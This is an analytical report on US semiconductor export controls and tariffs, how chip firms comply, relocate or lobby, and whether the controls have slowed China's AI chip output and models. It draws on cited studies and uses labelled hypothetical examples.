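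Sellers have to make similar checks. An exporter of AI chips must find out where its customer's ultimate parent is headquartered and, since November, who rents computing power from that customer. With small customers, the checks and the remaining risk of penalties can cost more than the business is worth. Suppose, hypothetically, that a customer brings in $100,000 of profit a year and costs $20,000 to check. If there is still a 1% chance that the goods reach a listed company, and the seller would then face $10 million in penalties, the expected loss is another $100,000. The seller is better off dropping the customer, even though the customer has very probably done nothing wrong.

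Some firms duplicate production so that each market has its own line. This usually costs more, just as two half-empty fabs cost more than a full one. Apple chose to build a second supply chain, while Nexperia ended up with two because of a dispute between its European and Chinese managers.

Firms tend to move assembly and packaging first. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025) notes that tariffs are often high on finished electronics but don't apply to the components inside them, so a company can avoid much of the cost by moving only the last step. It describes an emerging pattern in which large chip firms design in the United States, manufacture in Taiwan, package in Malaysia or Vietnam, and build the chips into products in Mexico or India. This reduces tariff costs but leaves firms exposed to a blockade of Taiwan, where the chips are still made.

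### Comply, relocate, lobby or leave

**Comply.** On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's board set up a committee of three directors to oversee national security and export controls. According to Nvidia, its security and trade compliance teams now report directly to this committee, and to the chief executive on daily matters. Staff who doubt a sale therefore have a route to the board that doesn't go through the chief executive. The committee will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. It is hard to tell how much of this Nvidia would have done without the Megaspeed scandal.

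**Relocate.** Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told analysts in May 2025 that most iPhones entering the United States that quarter would come from India (Fortune, 2025). Apple assembled about 55 million iPhones there in 2025, up from 36 million a year earlier and roughly a quarter of its total, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Now Makes About 25% of iPhones in India After China Pivot*. An expert interviewed by the German broadcaster DW estimated that making iPhones in India costs 5% to 10% more, and Indian subsidies offset some of the difference. India is therefore cheaper for American customers once the US tariff on Chinese phones exceeds the tariff on Indian phones by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. Where the two countries face the same tariff, Apple has no such reason to switch, and it still makes most iPhones in China.

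**Lobby.** In April 2026 ASML's American subsidiary disclosed that it had lobbied both houses of Congress and several departments, including Commerce, Defense and State, on the MATCH Act, which would bring allies' equipment controls into line with American ones. ASML US's *Lobbying Report* (2026) names the bill but not the company's position, which was presumably opposition. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of ASML's Chinese sales are at risk. The Dutch government lobbied too. In June its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress in Washington, a trip he called "exceptional", according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026).

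One response is to give up a market. Micron decided to stop supplying data centres in China after its server business there failed to recover from the 2023 ban, according to Reuters' *Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban* (2025). Micron earned $3.4 billion, or 12% of its revenue, from mainland China in its previous business year, but the exit affects only part of that. TechInformed reports that Micron will keep selling to Chinese carmakers and phone makers, and to two Chinese customers with large data centres abroad, one of them Lenovo.

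Complying with American rules may also become riskier. In April 2026 China issued new regulations on supply chain security. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes them as combining China's export controls and anti-sanctions rules into one system. IO+ reports that under Chinese decrees adopted this year, foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If the MATCH Act became law, ASML might be unable to comply with both American and Chinese rules.

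### What losing Chinese customers cost American suppliers

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a New York Fed study revised in 2025, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) measured what happens to American suppliers when BIS restricts their Chinese customers. They collected by hand the dates on which BIS added Chinese organisations to its lists, then used FactSet, a commercial database of business relationships, to find those organisations' American suppliers. Their stock market sample includes 156 affected suppliers and covers 2010 to 2022.

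To isolate the effect of the controls, the study compared each affected supplier with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but not to listed buyers. It followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after. If affected firms' sales fell by 5% while the others' sales grew by 3%, this method would attribute the difference of 8 percentage points to the controls.

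| Outcome for affected suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share price within 20 days | 2.5% lower |
| Revenue | 8.6% lower |
| Operating profit | Lower by about a quarter of its average |
| Employees | 6.6% fewer |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Bank lending | Fewer term loans, higher interest rates, shorter terms |

Changes in share prices are measured against how each stock would normally have moved given the wider market. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across all 156 suppliers. This total reflects what investors expected the controls to cost, not the sales actually lost.

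Three years later, the suppliers had no more American customers than before, and customers in allied countries had not made up for the loss. The suppliers also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than comparable firms did, and took on 60% to 68% fewer new Chinese customers. The paper suggests that suppliers feared these buyers would resell to listed companies or be listed themselves.

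Some choices in the study make the damage look more certain than it is. The yearly estimates leave out 17 of the 156 suppliers because a later listing lowered their share price more than the first one did. Including them gives similar but noisier results. FactSet relies on relationships that appear in public sources, and the study counts customers rather than dollars, so it would miss existing customers buying more. The fall in revenue suggests that any such purchases didn't make up the loss.

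Evidence from the 2014 US restrictions on exports to Russia supports the same conclusion. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 US Census Bureau working paper, finds that affected firms went on to export less of their other products, sell less to other countries, and cut their average payroll. The share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so more firms now face such effects.

### Why research spending rose anyway

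CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reached a more reassuring conclusion. Its author, Andreas Schumacher, read the earnings calls of the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index of large chip firms, to sort the companies by whether the controls had affected them. He then compared research spending in the two years before and after each set of restrictions.

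After the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, affected and unaffected companies both raised research spending by about 30%. Patent filings rose by 21% at affected companies and 12% at unaffected ones. After the October 2022 controls, affected companies raised research spending by 68% and unaffected companies by 27%. One researcher found no executive who reported that the controls had reduced innovation.

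Schumacher doesn't claim that the controls caused the increase. The most likely explanation is that the 2022 rules applied to the same companies that sell to AI data centres, and that market was booming. He also mentions subsidies, the firms' continued access to their best customers and suppliers, and market shares large enough to absorb some losses.

This result and the New York Fed's can both be true, as a hypothetical example shows. Two chip designers each start with $100 million in revenue and always spend the same share of it on research. One sells AI chips and loses 8.6% of its revenue to export controls.

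| | Revenue without controls | Revenue with controls | Growth in research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip designer | $160 million | $146 million | 46% |
| Other chip designer | $127 million | $127 million | 27% |

The controls left the AI chip designer $14 million poorer than it would have been, although comparing the two rows in the last column makes the controls look harmless or even helpful. Schumacher's method compares the two rows, while Crosignani and colleagues try to estimate the gap between the first two columns by finding similar firms that the controls didn't affect.

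The studies also cover different companies and outcomes. The New York Fed sample includes many industries and smaller suppliers, and most of its listings came before the boom in AI chips. Its investment results don't contradict CSIS's, since affected firms cut jobs but kept up their capital spending. Firms that expect to stay in business often protect their long-term projects first.

Nvidia is an extreme example of growth hiding lost sales. Its revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was 106% higher than a year before, even though its forecast for the next quarter assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China. When BIS brought in the remote-access rule in November, the investment bank Jefferies expected it to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. According to The Vanguard USA, Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, replied that the rule would not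 affect total revenue because Nvidia had a backlog of orders. She could be right as long as the backlog lasts, but the loss would appear once Nvidia could make enough chips for every customer.

Neither study can establish the effects over a decade. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) argues that lost Chinese sales will eventually reduce research funding, but it relies on modelled losses, not observed cuts in research spending. Companies that were already in trouble by September 2024 may have dropped out of the index Schumacher used, which would make the survivors look healthier than the industry. He could not yet use patents to study the 2022 controls, because applications take 18 months to become public. An American firm's research budget is also weak evidence of whether Chinese competitors are catching up or whether the controls made anyone safer.

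### Have supply chains moved or grown longer?

Between 2017 and 2025, Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan each increased their share of US imports by three to five percentage points, while China's share fell far more than any other country's, according to NBER's *Reallocation of Global Supply Chains* (2026). The McKinsey Global Institute found that the United States replaced two-thirds of the goods it had stopped buying from China in 2025, buying smartphones from India and laptops from Southeast Asia instead (Fortune, 2026).

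But customs officers record where a product last underwent substantial work, not where all its value came from. For example, a hypothetical $600 laptop might contain $350 of Chinese parts and $150 of parts from elsewhere, and cost $100 to assemble.

| Place of assembly | Recorded as imported from China | Value actually added in China |
|---|---|---|
| China | $600 | $450 |
| Vietnam | $0 | $350 |

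Moving a laptop's assembly from China to Vietnam cuts recorded imports from China by 100% but the laptop's Chinese content by only 22%. A Chinese ban on exporting the parts would therefore still stop production.

The best evidence on how much this happens comes from an earlier round of tariffs. *Just passing through?* (Zou and Gong, 2026) uses shipment records from 2018 and 2019 to track 1,360 firms in Vietnam that were already exporting to the United States in 2017. Some firms passed finished Chinese goods through Vietnam, starting with the first tariffs in 2018. Actual processing in Vietnam grew sharply only after May 2019, when the United States raised the tariff on its largest group of Chinese products from 10% to 25%. By that autumn, more exposed firms were importing 66% more Chinese components and exporting 98% more finished goods in the same product families.

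Local purchases of components also grew by 48%, but a substantial part of this consisted of Chinese components that local suppliers had imported and resold, so the increase is weaker evidence of an independent Vietnamese industry than it first appears. The growth in processing was mostly in consumer goods, with no significant effect for capital goods such as machinery. The sample accounts for only about 27% of Vietnam's exports to the United States and excludes firms that started exporting because of the tariffs, so it may miss some of the most opportunistic rerouting.

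More recent figures are rougher. The supply-chain software company Altana estimates that about $300 billion of goods enter the United States through Southeast Asia and Mexico each year, avoiding the tariffs meant for them (SupplyChainBrain, *Rerouted U.S. Imports Avoiding Trump's Tariffs Top $300B*). Altana sells software for tracing such goods, so it benefits from a large estimate. *¿Hecho en México?* (Johnson 2026) describes supply chains that run from China through another Asian country to Mexico so that the goods qualify for the North American trade agreement. Rerouting may be legal if enough work is done on the goods along the way.

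Some production has moved. Bown, in *How did Trump's 2025 trade war affect the decoupling of US–China supply chains?* (2026), found that American imports of smartphones, laptops and games consoles held up in 2025 because companies could quickly switch to suppliers they had already set up in India and Vietnam. Clothing and shoe importers mostly did not move, perhaps because the difference in tariffs was too small to justify it. He attributes much of the longer-term shift towards Taiwan and Mexico to purchases for AI data centres rather than an attempt to leave China.

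Final assembly of many electronics has moved out of China, but much of what goes into them still comes from there. Moving assembly is usually enough for a company to avoid a tariff, but the dependence risk that worries governments may be worse than it looks, since the Chinese supplier is now two or three steps away and harder to spot.

### Do chipmakers merely obey?

Firms appear to do more than simply comply with export controls, though they often describe their role that way. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the 2023 limits, and Jensen Huang has campaigned to sell chips to China. Firms also influenced the MATCH Act while Congress was still writing it.

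The bill's first version, introduced on 2 April 2026, alarmed equipment makers in America and abroad. Two weeks later its sponsor offered a narrower one. Freifeld of Reuters reported that the new version dropped a ban on selling China a type of etching machine made by Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Foreign firms would still need licences to service equipment in restricted Chinese plants, but officials would no longer refuse them by default. The restriction on ASML's immersion DUV machines stayed. Tom's Hardware calls the change to the etching rule "somewhat cosmetic", because existing controls already kept those tools from Chinese chipmakers.

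Firms in the industry also want different things. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam and KLA may not service advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may. An American company that can't get its own restrictions lifted has good reason to want them extended to its competitors. The disadvantage is real, since Crosignani and colleagues found that foreign suppliers' revenue rose after American controls were imposed on their Chinese customers, especially for suppliers based in allied countries.

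There is also a reasonable security argument against export controls. In CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study, calls them "a self-inflicted wound" that deprives America of its leverage over China. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman reply that the greater danger is a foreign rival making the sale instead, which helps China advance and takes market share from an American firm. They want to bring allies into the controls, which would also help American toolmakers most.

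Firms change the effect of a rule even when they don't lobby. Suppliers extend export controls beyond what BIS wrote when they drop Chinese customers that aren't on any list, and firms that ship Chinese parts through Vietnam make tariffs less effective than Washington intended. Lobbying does not always succeed either, since the MATCH Act is still due to go into the defence bill despite the efforts of ASML and the Dutch government.

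## Whether the restrictions have slowed China

The MATCH Act would tighten the controls on chipmaking machines, and the security case for it depends on such controls slowing China. People who think they do cite how few AI chips Huawei makes, while doubters cite Chinese AI models, which trail the best American ones by only months. Both groups have their facts right, but "slowed" can refer to chip production, model quality or other measures of progress.

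### Slowed compared with what?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that China and the United States had these amounts of AI computing power.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 600 |
| China | 10 | 60 |
| China if there had been no controls | 10 | 100 |

China's computing power grew sixfold, so it did not slow compared with its own past. It fell from a fifth of the American total to a tenth, but American companies might have widened their lead anyway because they had more money to spend. The effect of the controls is the difference between China's actual computing power and what it would have been without them, and nobody can observe the second figure.

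Even China's actual chip output and total compute are uncertain. Analysts infer chip output from memory supplies, company plans and trade records, and to estimate total compute they must also guess how many chips were smuggled in. The performance of China's AI models is easier to measure because anyone can test the published ones. China's military capability is mostly secret.

### Chip production

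Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

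These are theoretical peak speeds. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so the gap in practice is probably wider. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI splits the 2026 total by where the memory comes from:

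| Memory in the chip | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese firms can supply | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. It calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. Chips with Chinese HBM alone would leave Huawei with roughly one two-hundredth of Nvidia's compute output in 2026 and one hundredth in 2028. Epoch AI gets these ratios by multiplying two gaps:

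gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

Multiplying the two gaps gives about 200 in 2026 (73 × 2.7) and about 100 in 2028 (11 × 9). The memory gap shrinks because CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. By one forecast it will process 100,000 HBM wafers a month in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. The other gap grows because Nvidia is moving to manufacturing processes that SMIC can't match without EUV machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting.

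SMIC reported capacity of about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September 2026, 10% more than a year earlier (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). SMIC measures capacity in eight-inch equivalents, which are smaller than the wafers used in advanced fabs, and includes all its older processes, so the figure is a poor guide to its output of AI chips.

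SMIC's yields on AI chips are not public, but a standard formula shows why they matter so much. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, then:

yield = e^(–defects per square millimetre × chip area)

Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70% for a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would work. Last year's Ascend 910C used two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 uses two of about 400. The same calculation gives yields of 18% and 35% for these pieces, which probably explains why Huawei shrank them. Actual yields may be higher, since designers can switch off a faulty part of a large chip and sell the rest.

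Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. To work around this lack, Huawei plans to stack two layers of transistors, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports that a phone chip made this way in 2026 fits 54% more transistors into the same area, but it doesn't plan to use the technique in AI chips until 2030. Export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, earned about 27% of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Chinese firms seem to be spending most heavily on equipment that American rules don't restrict.

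### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The estimate relies on customs records and counts chips by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts them by owner instead. It puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025 and finds that it has fallen over time.

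The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, which make up about a third of China's total by Epoch AI's median estimate. Adding them would raise the figure from 5% to about 7.5%. Neither method includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so both understate what Chinese developers can use. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on China's AI computing clusters as a lower bound because outsiders can verify only some of them.

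Estimates of the American advantage vary accordingly. The customs figures imply that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, while 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) puts it at roughly 16 times. The advantage is probably growing. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so China has to expand at that rate to keep its share. But Huawei's chip output will grow by a factor of only about 1.9 in 2026.

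Export controls don't explain all of this. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would probably buy fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls. But they clearly want more than they have. In the six months to May 2026, companies asked Washington for permission to ship 3.4 million advanced chips to China. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Buyers often order too much in a shortage, but even half the requested chips would have nearly doubled China's compute if most of them were H200s.

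Beijing is responsible for part of the shortage because it has not let in the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Those chips have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the Ascend chips Huawei will make this year.

### The gap between models

To measure how far behind a Chinese model is, testers usually find the earliest American model that scored about as well and count the months between the two releases. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that the model's scores were closest to those of OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

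Many testers compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are similar because Chinese companies now publish most of the best open-weight models, but a strong Chinese model with private weights would not count on the open-weight side. The tests also differ. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses an index that combines many benchmarks, while Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used 70 tests of narrow hacking skills.

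Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. The best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models can, and the length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Open models are therefore about 4.4 months behind (5.5 × log₂(1.74)).

In December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, 93 days behind.

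| What the testers compared | Source | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability | Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Open and closed models, general ability | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open and closed models, hacking skills | AISI, in Clark | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
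| Open and closed models, task length | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Open and closed models, hacking skills | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 80,000 Hours | November 2026 | 6.5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer estimates may be more accurate. However, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

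Lags also vary from release to release. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's stronger model, Fable 5, on 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. K3 was therefore competitive with Fable 5 but not equal to it, and Moonshot had chosen the benchmarks.

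By late November the gap looked wide again. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. He thinks the lag could reach nine months. This doesn't necessarily contradict Raschka's figure of 93 days. If American scores rose steeply in the autumn, a model could be 18 points behind the leader and still match the leading score from three months earlier.

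No single measure goes back to 2022, but the gap was clearly much bigger in the early years. In 2023, Meta's open model Llama 2 scored about half as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo on a combination of four tests, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*. DeepSeek V3 came within two points of GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a Stanford report that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Since then, most estimates of the gap have stayed between three and eight months. So China caught up a great deal while the chip controls were in force, and then stopped catching up.

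### Why the model gap says little about chips

Chinese developers take about six months to match frontier models, much less time than China's share of compute would suggest. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with equally good algorithms but a seventh of its rival's training compute would need 8 × log₂(7), or about 22 months, to match the rival's model. With a sixteenth of the compute, it would need 32 months.

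One reason is that only part of a country's compute goes into its best model. American companies use much of theirs to serve customers, while a Chinese lab can put most of what it has into one training run. Moonshot has also been renting chips abroad that aren't counted in the national totals.

Another reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Straits Times article describing a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, reports that Chinese universities and companies do this widely. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance.

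If distillation is keeping the gap short, a short gap doesn't show that chip controls have failed. A longer gap next year might not show that they have worked either, because American companies are getting better at blocking distillation just as Washington restricts rented computing power. Sources quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) blame both for actual or expected delays. Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was late even before the November rule took effect, partly because of safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

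### Military capability

China's armed forces don't publish what their AI systems can do, so outsiders have no benchmark scores for them. The closest substitute is a test of hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 did much worse on such tests than the newest American models.

A model that lags behind can still be dangerous, though. Epoch AI found in October that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind in hacking skills, could produce working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It based them on security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users.

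The military also needs far fewer chips than the country as a whole. A few dozen H200s can run a large model for a single ministry, and Beijing can supply the military first. The controls may therefore have hurt Chinese companies a lot and the military only a little. The effect on the military would be larger if its uses came to need huge amounts of compute, or if it depended on civilian companies for frontier models.

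### Two readings of the evidence

Supporters of the controls think China would have closed the gap without them. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia, and Epoch AI's forecasts support this. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, is wary of American alarm about China but also thinks a shortage of advanced chips and memory is holding the country back. She notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but can't turn the extra power into compute without the chips.

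Critics think the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have ignored. Chinese makers delivered about 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Each lab that runs its models on Huawei's Ascend chips also finds faults that the company can fix.

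The Washington think tank IFP replies that Beijing would create demand for Huawei's chips whatever the United States sold, and that Huawei couldn't make enough of them.

Much of this disagreement goes away once the controls on chips are separated from the controls on chipmaking machines and memory. The chip controls raise demand for Huawei's products, while the machine and memory controls limit how many it can make. Suppose, hypothetically, that Chinese buyers want 1 million domestic chips when they can buy from Nvidia and 3 million when they can't. If Chinese factories can make only 1.5 million, the ban adds 500,000 domestic chips, and the unmet demand raises prices. The higher profits pay for factories that open years later. On these assumptions, the controls weaken China now but strengthen its chip industry later, and how much they strengthen it depends on whether the machine controls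 hold.

Three kinds of evidence could help to tell the readings apart.

| Evidence | If the controls mainly hold China back | If they mainly build up its industry |
|---|---|---|
| Products that need restricted machines | They lag behind other Chinese chips | They improve fastest, because buyers need them most |
| Timing of Chinese investment | It follows older state plans | It jumps after each new American rule |
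| What buyers do when Nvidia's chips return | They go back to Nvidia | They stay with Huawei |

CXMT has quickly gained ground in ordinary memory but is only starting to make HBM in volume, which fits the middle column. But HBM is harder to make, so CXMT might have learned to make it later even without the restrictions. Beijing wanted self-reliance long before 2022, but the restrictions on Huawei and ZTE made that goal more urgent. Buyers' large orders for the H200 suggest that they would have gone back to Nvidia, but Beijing cut that test short in 2026 by keeping most of the chips out.

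### Why a clean test is hard

The obvious way to study Chinese firms is to use Crosignani and colleagues' method and compare the revenue, research spending and patents of companies on the Entity List with those of similar Chinese companies that BIS left off.

Comparing listed companies with unlisted ones has serious problems. BIS lists companies partly because they are advancing quickly, so they might outgrow the others even if the listing hurt them. Beijing may respond to a listing with subsidies, which would make the controls look harmless to the firm while costing the state a great deal. Listings also affect unlisted companies, since American suppliers dropped many of them as a precaution. If a listing cut a firm's revenue by 10% and this caution cut unlisted firms' revenue by 6%, the comparison would show an effect of only 4 percentage points. Patents are an especially weak measure, because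 a company that can't buy a foreign part may file many patents on a worse copy of it.

The New York Fed study found extra revenue at foreign suppliers, which suggests that listed Chinese companies replaced at least some American products with imports from elsewhere. If so, the earlier controls, most of which the United States imposed alone, held those companies back less than a joint ban would have.

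The policy has also kept changing. The United States restricted the H800 and later the H20, then allowed the H20 again and, after that, the much faster H200. A study that labels every year after October 2022 "controlled" would average over periods with very different rules.

Huawei also obtained about $500 million worth of advanced wafers from TSMC through another company in 2024, and Chinese firms bought millions of HBM stacks before the controls on memory took effect. Huawei was still building chips from those stacks in 2026, so the controls announced in December 2024 have hardly begun to affect its output. The effect of the November 2026 rule on rented computing power should start to appear in Chinese models in 2027, if Washington keeps the rule that long.

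## Telling security measures from protection and revenue

Slowing China's military is a security aim, but governments also restrict trade to help home producers, raise money or win concessions. They have a reason to describe these restrictions as security measures too, because courts and trading partners usually examine security measures less closely than ordinary ones.

Protectionism means shielding domestic producers from foreign competition. A government can defend almost any tariff as a security measure, because a country that makes its own chips is less vulnerable if foreign suppliers cut it off.

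Raising revenue conflicts with the security goal of reducing dependence on foreign suppliers, because at a given rate a tariff raises less the more it cuts imports. A 25% tariff raises $2.5 billion if $10 billion of imports continue unchanged, and nothing if they stop. High revenue from a security tariff is therefore partly a sign that the tariff isn't working.

Bargaining means imposing or threatening a restriction to trade it away. It can look like a security measure because the other side may offer something that does make the country safer, such as a new factory or a steady supply of magnets.

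Security, protection and revenue aims often mix. In November 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) proposed tariffs of up to 15% on Korean goods, and higher ones if Seoul invests too little in the United States. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea's chip expansion* reports that USTR complained that Korea's state-backed chip expansion exceeds demand and makes the United States more dependent on Korean suppliers. But the wider tariff package announced that day exempts chips, according to *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* in Taiwan's UDN. The tariffs would therefore fall on Korean exporters of other goods, although the complaint is largely about chips.

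### Four tests

Outsiders can rarely see a government's motives, but they can check a measure against the reason the government gives for it:

1. Does the measure fall on the stated threat?
2. Does it apply to allies who pose no threat?
3. Would the government drop it for money or a concession?
4. Is there a less costly way to the same end?

A bad answer to one of these questions is evidence of another motive but doesn't prove it. A friendly country can pose a danger without meaning to, since China could blockade Taiwan and smugglers can route chips through Singapore. A government may also trade away a real security measure to get something it needs more, as the United States did when it suspended the 50% rule to maintain its supply of rare earths. The question about money and concessions is most useful when the payment is unrelated to the threat. A cheaper alternative counts against a measure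 only if it would work about as well.

Here is how three American measures do. The last two are legally the same tariff, but officials have given different reasons for it.

| | October 2022 chip controls | 2026 chip tariff, as a cure for dependence | 25% charge on H200s bound for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls on the stated threat? | Mostly, though civilian buyers lose out too | Barely, because most chips for American use are exempt | No, an army can use a taxed chip as well as an untaxed one |
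| Applies to harmless allies? | Licences for China only at first, but allied firms lost sales | Yes, it covers all countries | Hardly, since allied buyers can ship straight from Taiwan |
| Dropped for money or a concession? | Not at first, partly since 2025 | Partly, in return for American plants | The payment is the purpose |
| Less costly way? | Disputed | Subsidies and stockpiles | Yes, testing the chips in Taiwan |

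The October 2022 controls have the strongest case for being security measures. Protectionism is an unlikely motive because American suppliers bore much of the cost in lost sales. The controls' breadth makes the motive less clear, because they covered every buyer in China. BIS said it couldn't reliably separate military from civilian users, but such broad controls would also suit a government that wanted to hold back a rival's whole economy.

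President Trump eased the policy on 8 December 2025 by allowing H200 sales in return for a 25% payment. Although the payment suggests he was trading security for revenue, some of his advisers believed that sales would weaken Huawei and so make the United States safer. The reversal is also little evidence of what the officials who wrote the 2022 rules wanted, since they had left office.

The chip tariff fits its stated purpose poorly. The proclamation, as printed in the Federal Register, identifies the threat as American dependence on foreign chips for uses such as missile guidance, nuclear reactor safety systems and pacemakers, but it exempts most chips imported for use in the United States. Defenders can reply that this is only the first phase, meant to give negotiators time. In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broad tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that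 commit to American manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. That would fit the threat better, because companies would earn exemptions by committing to manufacturing that reduces dependence. It would also tax imports from allies and cost American buyers much more. The government had not published a rate by late November.

### A fee routed through customs

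The charge on H200 sales has the weakest claim to being a security measure. Trump announced it two weeks before the Commerce Secretary sent him the report that is the tariff's legal basis. The chips incur the tariff when they enter the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China. US customs normally refunds most of the duty on imports that leave the country again, a practice called drawback. The proclamation rules out drawback for this tariff, so the duty is not refunded even on chips that are only passing through.

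CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) concludes that the two policies together amount to a 25% export fee, and that the testing requirement may be a way around the constitutional ban on export taxes. The testing checks that the chips are no faster than the licence allows, but a laboratory in Taiwan could do that too. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* cites an estimate of $6.5 billion in revenue, only about 0.13% of US tax revenue.

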